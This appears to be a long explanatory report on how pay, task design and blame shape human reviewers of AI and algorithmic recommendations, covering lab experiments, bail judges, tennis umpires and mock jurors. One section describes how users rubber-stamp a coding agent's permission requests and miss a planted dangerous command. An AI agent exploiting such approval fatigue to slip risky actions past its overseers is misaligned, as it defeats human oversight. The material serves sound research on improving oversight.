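Fahn and colleagues concentrate on a different change, assuming that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Suppose a good result is worth 10 to the firm, low effort achieves it 60% of the time, and the worker's alternative to this job is worth 0.8. Before AI, high effort costs her 4 and low effort 2. The firm pays 2/0.4 = 5 for a good result and keeps 5, and she has 1 left after the cost of her effort.

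AI then lowers the two costs to 3.5 and 0.5, but the wage needed for careful work rises to 3/0.4 = 7.5 because low effort now saves her more. The firm does better by offering a flat 1.3 for low effort, which leaves it with 4.7 on average and her with 0.8. She and the firm are both worse off than before AI. The firm might prefer to keep AI out, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't prevent or even see their workers' use of it.

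The result depends on the assumption about effort. If a tool reduced the effort of careful checking by more than it reduced the effort of coasting, for instance by showing the reviewer which document contradicts the flag, the wage needed to get careful checking would fall.

### Reviewers who care about more than pay

Reviewers may also care about claimants or take pride in doing the job properly, and these motives have different effects in the effort model. Suppose the reviewer regrets each error she lets through as much as losing m in pay. She then chooses e = p(R + m), so regret affects her effort in the same way as accuracy pay, and its effect also shrinks as errors become rarer. With no bonus and m = 50, her effort is 0.5 when the model errs once in a hundred files and 0.05 when it errs once in a thousand.

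Now suppose that she dislikes signing a file she hasn't read, whatever it contains, so each unit of effort is worth an extra g to her. She chooses e = pR + g, and the g term remains however good the model becomes. A professional norm of reading every file can therefore sustain effort as a sentinel bonus does, but concern about outcomes can't. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That follows for norms about outcomes, but whether it holds for norms about conduct depends on how well the habit of reading survives hundreds of files in which reading changed nothing.

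There is some evidence that reviewers check less carefully when the AI is better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none. This fits the effort model, but a habit of trust unrelated to pay could also explain it. Experiments that vary the bonus can help separate the two explanations.

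The reviewer also has to act on her estimate of p, which is hard to form when errors are rare. If the model errs once in a thousand files, she has a 74% chance of seeing no error in her first 300, and she may conclude that it never errs. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. When workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result, because they can spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. When they overestimate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Sentinel pay avoids part of this problem because the reviewer needs to know only how often the office plants errors, and the office can tell her.

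Attention is also only partly a matter of choice. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. The stakes for the driver were high, and included a later charge of negligent homicide. JOLT Digest cites this as an example of people disengaging when they passively monitor a system that usually works. A bonus can't replace regular breaks from such monitoring. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection to prevent their performance from declining, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

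Skill can fade along with attention, which means that the same effort catches fewer errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

h_min = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from its failures, and γ is the rate at which skill fades without practice. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. Planting errors in 5% of files would also help, reducing the 91% to about 63% if the reviewer learns as much from planted errors as from real ones.

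## Do payments and task design change how people review?

Yin and colleagues tested their sentinel bonus only on simulated reviewers. Other researchers have had people review a model's answers while varying their pay, the work needed to make a correction, or the model's reliability. Two of these experiments varied pay, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### When accepting a worse answer pays

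Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who sees a model's answer and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A correct final answer earns her γ and a wrong one costs her β, whichever of them produced it. Solving also costs her effort λ, whether or not she gets it right. If the model is right with probability P_AI, accepting is worth

P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β

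If she would be right with probability P_H, solving is worth

P_H · γ − (1 − P_H) · β − λ

The difference between the two is (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) + λ, so she does at least as well by accepting whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the allowance she makes for the model because accepting its answer takes no effort. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving takes effort that she values at 1.2 pence. The allowance is 1.2/6 = 0.2, so if she is right 80% of the time, she will accept answers from any model that is right at least 60% of the time. If the model is right 65% of the time, accepting is worth 3.9 pence to her on average, while solving is worth 4.8 pence minus 1.2 pence for the effort, or 3.6 pence.

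This is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. But she has not misjudged anything, and telling her the model's exact accuracy would not change her choice. Higher stakes reduce how much accuracy she will give up to save effort, though that amount reaches zero only if solving the task herself takes no effort.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for solving a case correctly. The rule becomes

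P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ · P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

and a bonus of λ/P_H, here 1.5 pence, cancels the allowance. A larger bonus overshoots. At 3 pence her threshold reaches 100%, so she would redo the work of any model that ever made a mistake. To set the bonus correctly, the office would have to know her effort and her accuracy on each kind of case, and both are hard to observe.

### Three ways to pay up to £1.80

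To test the idea, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with a model's label and a rough level of confidence. Participants could follow the label or open a grid of the categories and solve the photograph themselves. People and the model did equally well on ten photographs, the model did better on another ten, and people did better on the rest.

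Each group had 60 people. The baseline group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The flat-bonus group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had chosen to solve the task themselves. The targeted-bonus group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 if they had solved the task themselves and the model's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was £1.80, which implies that the targeted bonus applied to half the photographs.

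| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Accuracy where people do better | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| Accuracy where the model does better | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Share of model answers accepted | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| "Solved" with the same label as the model | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

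Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the model's answer, an effect too large to be chance. The differences in overall accuracy are far less certain. They are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results, but their test statistics are about ten times what groups of this size would ordinarily produce. The ranking of the three arms is therefore only suggestive. The 7-point gain where people do better than the model is more promising, but is still only a quarter of a standard deviation.

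The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it made the task more mentally demanding. Each person gave roughly 16.3 correct answers at baseline, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one (accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs finished). An office with a long queue of claims might care about the number of correct answers as much as the error rate.

### How people gamed the flat bonus

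People earned the flat bonus by pressing "solve" and then giving the right answer, but they had already seen the model's label by then. If the label was right, accepting it earned 3 pence, while pressing "solve" and picking the same label from the grid earned 6 pence for almost no extra effort. Accepting the label therefore never paid more, however good the model was. One participant said that when the AI agreed with them, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

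Some of the matching answers must have been honest, since a person who really solves a photograph that the model got right will usually choose the same label. The flat-bonus group also solved more photographs, which would have produced more matches even if nobody had copied. But this group finished the most photographs in the five minutes and claimed to have solved 87% of them, so it is unlikely to have examined them all carefully.

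The targeted bonus, which was offered only where the model was likely to be wrong, made copying less attractive. In both arms, the button was only a proxy for independent thought. A benefits office that paid extra for each "independent assessment" would have the same problem if its reviewers could see the model's score first, because they could copy it and still collect the payment.

### A prize for accuracy and a box to fill in

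*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against the original tables from company reports. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them themselves so that they could control the errors.

The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups (a 2×2×2 design). Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Half began with three correct suggestions and half with three wrong ones. Half learned that the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95.

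Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a consistent effect. When people had to type in a correction, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

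The extra work therefore changed which errors people made more than how many they made. In the same way, the benefits reviewer's threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.4 when every stopped payment required a report. If overriding the model requires the paperwork instead, more of the model's mistakes get through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person who judges it.

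The bonus may have failed because it was small and hard to win. If extra care had doubled a participant's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, it would have earned them an average of 7.5 pence more over ten tables, or less than a penny for a table that took about a minute. Lack of knowledge was another obstacle. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues think many participants were already doing their best.

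Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographics did. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the participants had answered the attitude survey. Scepticism also cannot be randomly assigned, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

### Two kinds of payment

The two experiments paid for different things. A reviewer can earn a reward for accuracy either by accepting a correct answer or by working one out, so the reward gives her little extra reason to do the work. A bonus for solving is paid only if she works the answer out herself. In the earlier example, the reviewer accepted answers from a model up to 20 percentage points less accurate than she was. An extra penny for every correct answer reduces the gap she tolerates to 17 points, while the same penny paid only for answers she solves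 correctly herself reduces it to 7.

Beck and colleagues offered a small amount of the weaker kind of payment, and their result roughly matches what the accept-or-solve rule predicts. More than half of the suggestions they scored were wrong, so the result isn't an example of accuracy pay becoming less effective as models improve.

Holstein and colleagues can't show whether paying for accuracy works better than a fixed fee, because even their baseline group earned money for each correct answer. A direct comparison would need both kinds of payment and a fixed fee in the same task.

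### Less effort when the model is confident

Reviewers also decide where to spend their effort. In the first stage of their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and giving more accurate estimates of their own improved their chances in a $20 lottery. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

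Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment, in which recruiters with a better AI became careless, is the usual evidence for this effect. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise AI assessments reduced effort in that experiment by nearly 40%. In the second stage of their own experiment, showing people the AI's estimate instead of hiding it reduced effort by only about a tenth.

The drop in effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made participants' own information 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer when the AI rated a statement false with fairly high confidence. Across all statements, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points. Spending less time on statements where the AI's confidence is high can be a sensible use of limited time.

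Participants followed confident AI estimates too little and would have been right more often if they had accepted them. Correcting their overconfidence in their own judgement would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. A person can skip the web search and still overrule the AI, so low effort and overreliance are separate problems.

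The August 2026 version of the paper also includes predictions for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly on its own. Accuracy is predicted to fall to 83.0% if people saw Sol's estimates and made every decision, and to be 86.7% if they received only the 13.9% of statements on which Sol was least certain. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to those of GPT-4o, the model in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the pay, so the experiment can't show whether a different bonus would have made people better at using the AI.

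### Physicians with a failing model

The AI in the fact-checking experiment gave well-calibrated probabilities. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied what happens when an AI becomes much less accurate than its users were told, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In their trial, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They were told the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

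The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians gave the same answer as the AI 42% of the time. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the AI's decline without a prompt, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Half the physicians had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It didn't help this group, whose final answers in the last block were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided diagnoses stayed about equally accurate throughout.

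Saving effort is a poor explanation for this, because these physicians had already made a diagnosis. Without λ, the accept-or-solve rule depends on how accurate the reviewer believes she and the model are. A physician who thinks the AI is right 96% of the time and she is right 80% of the time should switch to its answer. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the disagreements led physicians to question themselves instead of the system.

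The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In the last block the researchers also paired the sounds with images from different recordings, and the effect of that mismatch cannot be separated from that of the AI's errors. The trial did not vary pay. But a bonus for solving cases would do little for a reviewer who solves the case and then defers to a model she wrongly trusts, because she needs up-to-date information about how often the model is wrong.

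### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents often have to review many small actions in quick succession. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

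A careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

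Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, and people may look more closely when their own work is at risk. Still, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and they were presumably using the agent for real work.

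Users have little incentive to read a command before approving it, because reading takes time and rarely reveals anything wrong, while approving takes a moment and lets the agent continue. A user may face dozens or hundreds of these approval requests in a day. Plans come up less often, and rejecting one can directly improve the result the user wants. That may be why people push back on plans more, although some rejections probably just mean the user wanted something different.

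Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that the user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that long use of automation wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about attention, but it isn't evidence of lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on studies of other kinds of AI use and on users' own accounts.

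They propose changes to both the task and the rewards. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, so that it interrupts the reviewer less often. Organisations could schedule breaks, plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss one a rest or more training. They could also drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval. That separation is hard when a programmer supervises her own agent.

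Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test its proposals together. One proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's, which did not help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' trial. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking review times and override rates is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve those numbers.

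### From pennies to salaries

Much of this evidence comes from people doing short tasks online for small sums. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. In 47 of them, the researchers described both a base payment and a bonus. One study, for example, paid $1 for taking part and $2 to motivate performance. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount of base pay. Kaur and colleagues warn that money, rather than the stakes of the decision, can become the main motive in such studies, where a participant playing a judge risks only a small payment and decides no real defendant's case.

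Small payments are not a problem in themselves, because the accept-or-solve rule depends on the ratio of effort to reward. Effort worth 1.2 pence for a 6-pence reward should lead to the same choice as effort worth £1.20 for a £6 reward. But a salaried reviewer usually earns nothing extra for getting a file right, and her penalty for an error may be mostly blame that she rarely receives. If γ and β are both close to zero, she may accept a much worse model than the people in these experiments did.

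Professionals may also make different mistakes from online participants. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their online participants, who overrated their own judgement, with radiologists in an earlier study, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better and be more suspicious of outside advice.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to a workplace than its size. Beck and colleagues note that survey researchers have long seen people give whichever answer spares them a follow-up question, so the reluctance to make laborious corrections is not unique to work with AI. But a benefits office can't work out how much to pay its reviewers from a five-minute task in which a 3-pence bonus cut acceptance from 51% to 13%. It would have to try different payments with its own staff, on files whose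 correct answers it already knows, for long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

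## How do blame and reputation affect overriding?

For a salaried reviewer, the main penalty for an error is often blame, and the amount may depend on whether she followed the system or overrode it. If she pays a fraudulent claim, she can point to the model's score if the model had cleared it, but if the model had flagged it, the file shows that she ignored a warning.

People can defer to a system for reasons other than fear of blame. They may be anchoring (staying close to the first suggestion they saw) or learning something about the case from the recommendation. Studies of bail judges, tennis umpires and mock jurors differ in how well they separate these explanations.

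### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky judges often decide by phone, in a few minutes, whether a defendant has to post money to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a defendant who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500.

From March 2011, court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist, which added 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, and judges heard the label but not the score. In June 2011 a new state law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

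Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, with data on about 131,000 cases. In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone without money bail pays a reputational cost c_m if he misses court or is rearrested, which has probability p_m. If she demands money, he stays in jail with probability p_d, at a cost to her of c_d. She demands money when

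p_m · c_m > p_d · c_d

The threshold rule also applies here, with losses that come from the judge's reputation. Suppose half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and the judge loses 1 for each detention and 5 for each visible mistake. She then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release reduces her loss from a visible mistake to 4, her threshold rises to 12.5% and she releases more people.

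After the new law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting level of 31%. The risk labels were already available before the law, so this rise suggests that recommendations did more than pass on predictions. But the law also required judges to consider the labels, so some may have been responding to labels they had not asked for before.

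To remove that effect, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the boundaries between risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges released those just below each boundary without money bail.

| Boundary | Gap before June 2011 | Gap afterwards | What changes at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | The label, and after June 2011 the recommendation |
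| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | The label only |

The gap at the upper boundary grew by 6.2 points. At the lower boundary, the earlier gap was about 80% of the later one, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. Newly heard labels could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for these marginal cases. The March 2024 version of Albright's paper had put the increase at 50%.

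Albright also looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that these defendants are low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions rose for this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### How much of this is blame?

These results make it unlikely that judges were learning about the defendant from the recommendation, because it followed mechanically from a label they could already hear. They may still have learned what the label meant. "Moderate" could mean a 10% or a 40% chance of misconduct, and a law recommending release suggests that the chance is fairly low. That is a poor explanation for the defendants with no risk factors, but it could apply near the upper boundary.

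Anchoring is harder to rule out. A judge with a few minutes for each case may start from the recommended decision. She may also believe that she should do what the legislature asks. Albright did not measure blame, and says only that the results are consistent with a recommendation making mistakes less harmful to the judge. The direct evidence for blame is anecdotal, such as a report Albright cites that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

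Whatever the mechanism, the recommendations fell far short of determining judges' decisions. Judges still demanded money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4. The release rate also includes defendants who paid to get out, so it can rise by less than the use of lenient bail does. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research on risk assessments in criminal courts and concludes that these assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

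### Judges facing an election

If blame matters, judges should respond to a recommendation differently when they have more to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for reelection in 2017, and the other 38 were the comparison group.

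The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants, and judges released about two thirds of them. Just before the election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

Learning or anchoring alone cannot easily explain the timing. The algorithm was no more informative in the weeks before the vote, and its recommendation was no easier to anchor on. But the judges may have become harsher for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. *Criminal punishment and politics* (2012) describes research in which elected judges gave sentences up to 10% longer in the last three months before an election than at the start of their terms. For a high-risk defendant, following the algorithm means being harsh, so these cases alone cannot show whether the judge wanted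 the algorithm as protection from blame or just wanted to look tough.

### Most overrides make decisions worse

Blame that discourages overriding does harm only if the overrides are good. In their separate study of judges in one large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that most overrides were not. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it perfectly. In this comparison, a judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people would match the algorithm, and any remaining difference reflects how well she picks the cases to override. The researchers addressed the selective labels problem by using differences between judges who received cases more or less at random.

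For 90% of the judges, the people they released committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released at the same rate. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But the two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so an organisation cannot find its good reviewers by counting overrides.

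The two studies seem to conflict, because if most overrides are bad, judges who follow the algorithm more closely before an election should reduce misconduct. But the reduction might be too small to notice. Suppose election pressure led judges to detain an extra tenth of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, or 2% of all defendants. If three in ten of those would have missed court or been rearrested, total misconduct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 16%. That would be hard to detect with 17 judges. For each case of misconduct prevented, the judges would also have jailed more than two people who would have caused no trouble.

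### Umpires who can be overruled

Bail judges see the algorithm's recommendation before they decide, so anchoring is always a possible explanation, but tennis umpires make their calls before they see the machine's result. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 mm, shows on a large screen where the ball landed. If Hawk-Eye's result differs from the umpire's call, the call is overturned in front of the crowd.

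*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 matches played before this review system began with 589 played after. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, umpires' error rate on their own calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, from 13.9%, but the fall is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the type of point and match. Final decisions improved much more because players could have mistakes corrected, one of the researchers told Kellogg Insight (*AI Has Entered the Court*, 2024).

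Umpires also began to make different mistakes. They called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of a line "in" before review and 49% afterwards. The share of balls landing just out that they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.5 points, from about 25%. Wrong "out" calls on balls up to 40 mm inside the line fell by 4 to 8 points. On the closest serves, the total mistake rate rose by 7.3 points, from 31.9%.

The rules of tennis give umpires a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball in to wrongly calling it out. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge gives the point to the challenger. Wrongly calling it out stops a rally that can't be resumed, so she has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and one of the players may be furious.

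Almog and colleagues estimated how much umpires dislike being overruled. They first inferred how burdensome umpires found close attention from how accurate they chose to be in the earlier matches. They then estimated how strong the dislike of being overruled would have to be to explain the calls in the later matches. On their scale, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0.

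| Call | Estimated value to the umpire |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 |
| Wrong, and nobody corrects it | 0 |
| Wrongly called in, then overruled | 0.10 |
| Wrongly called out, then overruled | −0.37 |

For umpires, being overruled on an "in" call is about as bad as leaving the mistake uncorrected, and being overruled on an "out" call is worse. If they cared only about the right player getting the point, an overruled mistake would be worth 1, the same as a correct call, because the review has repaired it. The loss from a wrong "out" call, compared with a correct one, is 1.37 instead of 1, so Almog and colleagues say that umpires came to care 37% more about this error.

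Career worries probably don't explain the change, because the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in this period. Television already had access to Hawk-Eye's readings before 2006, so the new element was its power to publicly overrule the umpire. Umpires could not have anchored on Hawk-Eye's answer or learned from it before making a call.

Umpires could also have learned from earlier reviews. They had been calling too few of the closest balls in, and afterwards their calls came closer to the true share of just over 51%. The change also took more than a year to appear fully, as gradual learning would. But total mistakes on the closest serves rose, when they should have fallen if umpires had only been correcting an old bias. The 37% figure is based on the assumption that the whole change came from dislike of being overruled, so it would be too high if some of the change came from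 learning. It also comes from a comparison over time, without a group of similar umpires who never faced review.

### What mock jurors think of radiologists

Doctors who disagree with an AI may have to explain their decision to a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports the main results.

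| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who found a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both cases.

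Mock jurors may be blaming the radiologist for missing a bleed she should have seen, rather than for disagreeing with the AI. The AI's success in finding the bleed is evidence that it was visible, so a careful radiologist should perhaps have seen it too. A high rate of false alarms weakens that evidence and also gives her a better reason for dismissing the flag. The experiment does not show which of these effects mattered more, but this makes little difference to her incentives, because a missed finding is riskier for her in either case when the AI has flagged it.

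A radiologist can reduce her risk of blame by reading the scan twice. In a follow-up experiment that Radiology Business describes in *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already on it. Only 53% blamed one who read the scan twice. Her final answer was the same in both cases, but the second reading was evidence of care. It also took time, and hospitals often buy the AI to save time.

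Other experiments measured blame for choosing a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and ran it with German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to judge such cases.

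| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Five times standard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Five times standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Each pair of rows compares doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm. In 2020, following the AI gave doctors an advantage of 1.22 points for either dose. In 2023 the advantage was only 0.42 points. Among the German doctors it was 0.24 points for the standard dose, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.76 points for the larger one. Following an AI therefore seems to protect doctors, but the protection may have shrunk in the United States, and doctors who stick to standard care get less of it from fellow doctors than from the public.

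These experiments measure how people assign blame, so anchoring by the doctor can't explain the results. But they don't show how doctors respond, and participants only read a short description online, with no opposing experts and no discussion among jurors. Some evidence suggests that doctors expect this kind of blame. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers of brain scans said that legal concerns made it hard not to follow up on an AI's positive findings. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep those findings permanently on the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them later.

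### The reviewer's payoff table

The studies suggest the following payoffs for a reviewer who sees a recommendation before she decides.

| | She turns out to be right | She turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system | No blame and little credit | Some blame, which she shares with whoever designed or chose the system |
| Overrides the system | Little credit, and often no proof that she was right | More blame, with the rejected recommendation on file |

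The evidence is better for the right-hand column. The patient came to harm in every version of the medical experiments, so they don't show how people judge an override that succeeds. The entries for being right are inferred from how rarely anyone checks. If the benefits reviewer rejects a fraud flag and pays an honest claimant, usually nothing happens that would prove her right. A law that requires human oversight gives her the power to override but doesn't change these payoffs.

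Under this table, she has two thresholds. Her penalties were 1 for a wrongful stop and 4 for a missed fraud, which gave a single threshold of 0.2. Now suppose that agreeing with the model halves the penalty for an error and disagreeing raises it by half.

| | Penalty for a wrongful stop | Penalty for a missed fraud | Stops the payment if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 0.5 | 6 | 8% |
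| Model clears the claim | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |

If two claims each have a 30% chance of fraud, she will now stop the one the model flagged and pay the one it cleared. She will even stop a flagged payment when she is 90% sure the claimant is honest. An auditor who looked only at her decisions might conclude that she trusts the model too much, although she has used every probability correctly.

The effect can also be useful. If she reviews all 1,000 claims and the office flags only those scoring above 0.70, she stops 200 payments instead of 400. Wrongful stops fall from 185 to 45, and the social cost falls from 1,725 to 525. Kentucky's legislature did something similar when it recommended release for defendants whom judges had been reluctant to release. But she would stop all 1,000 payments if the office flagged every claim, so whoever sets the cut-off has much influence over decisions that are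 officially hers.

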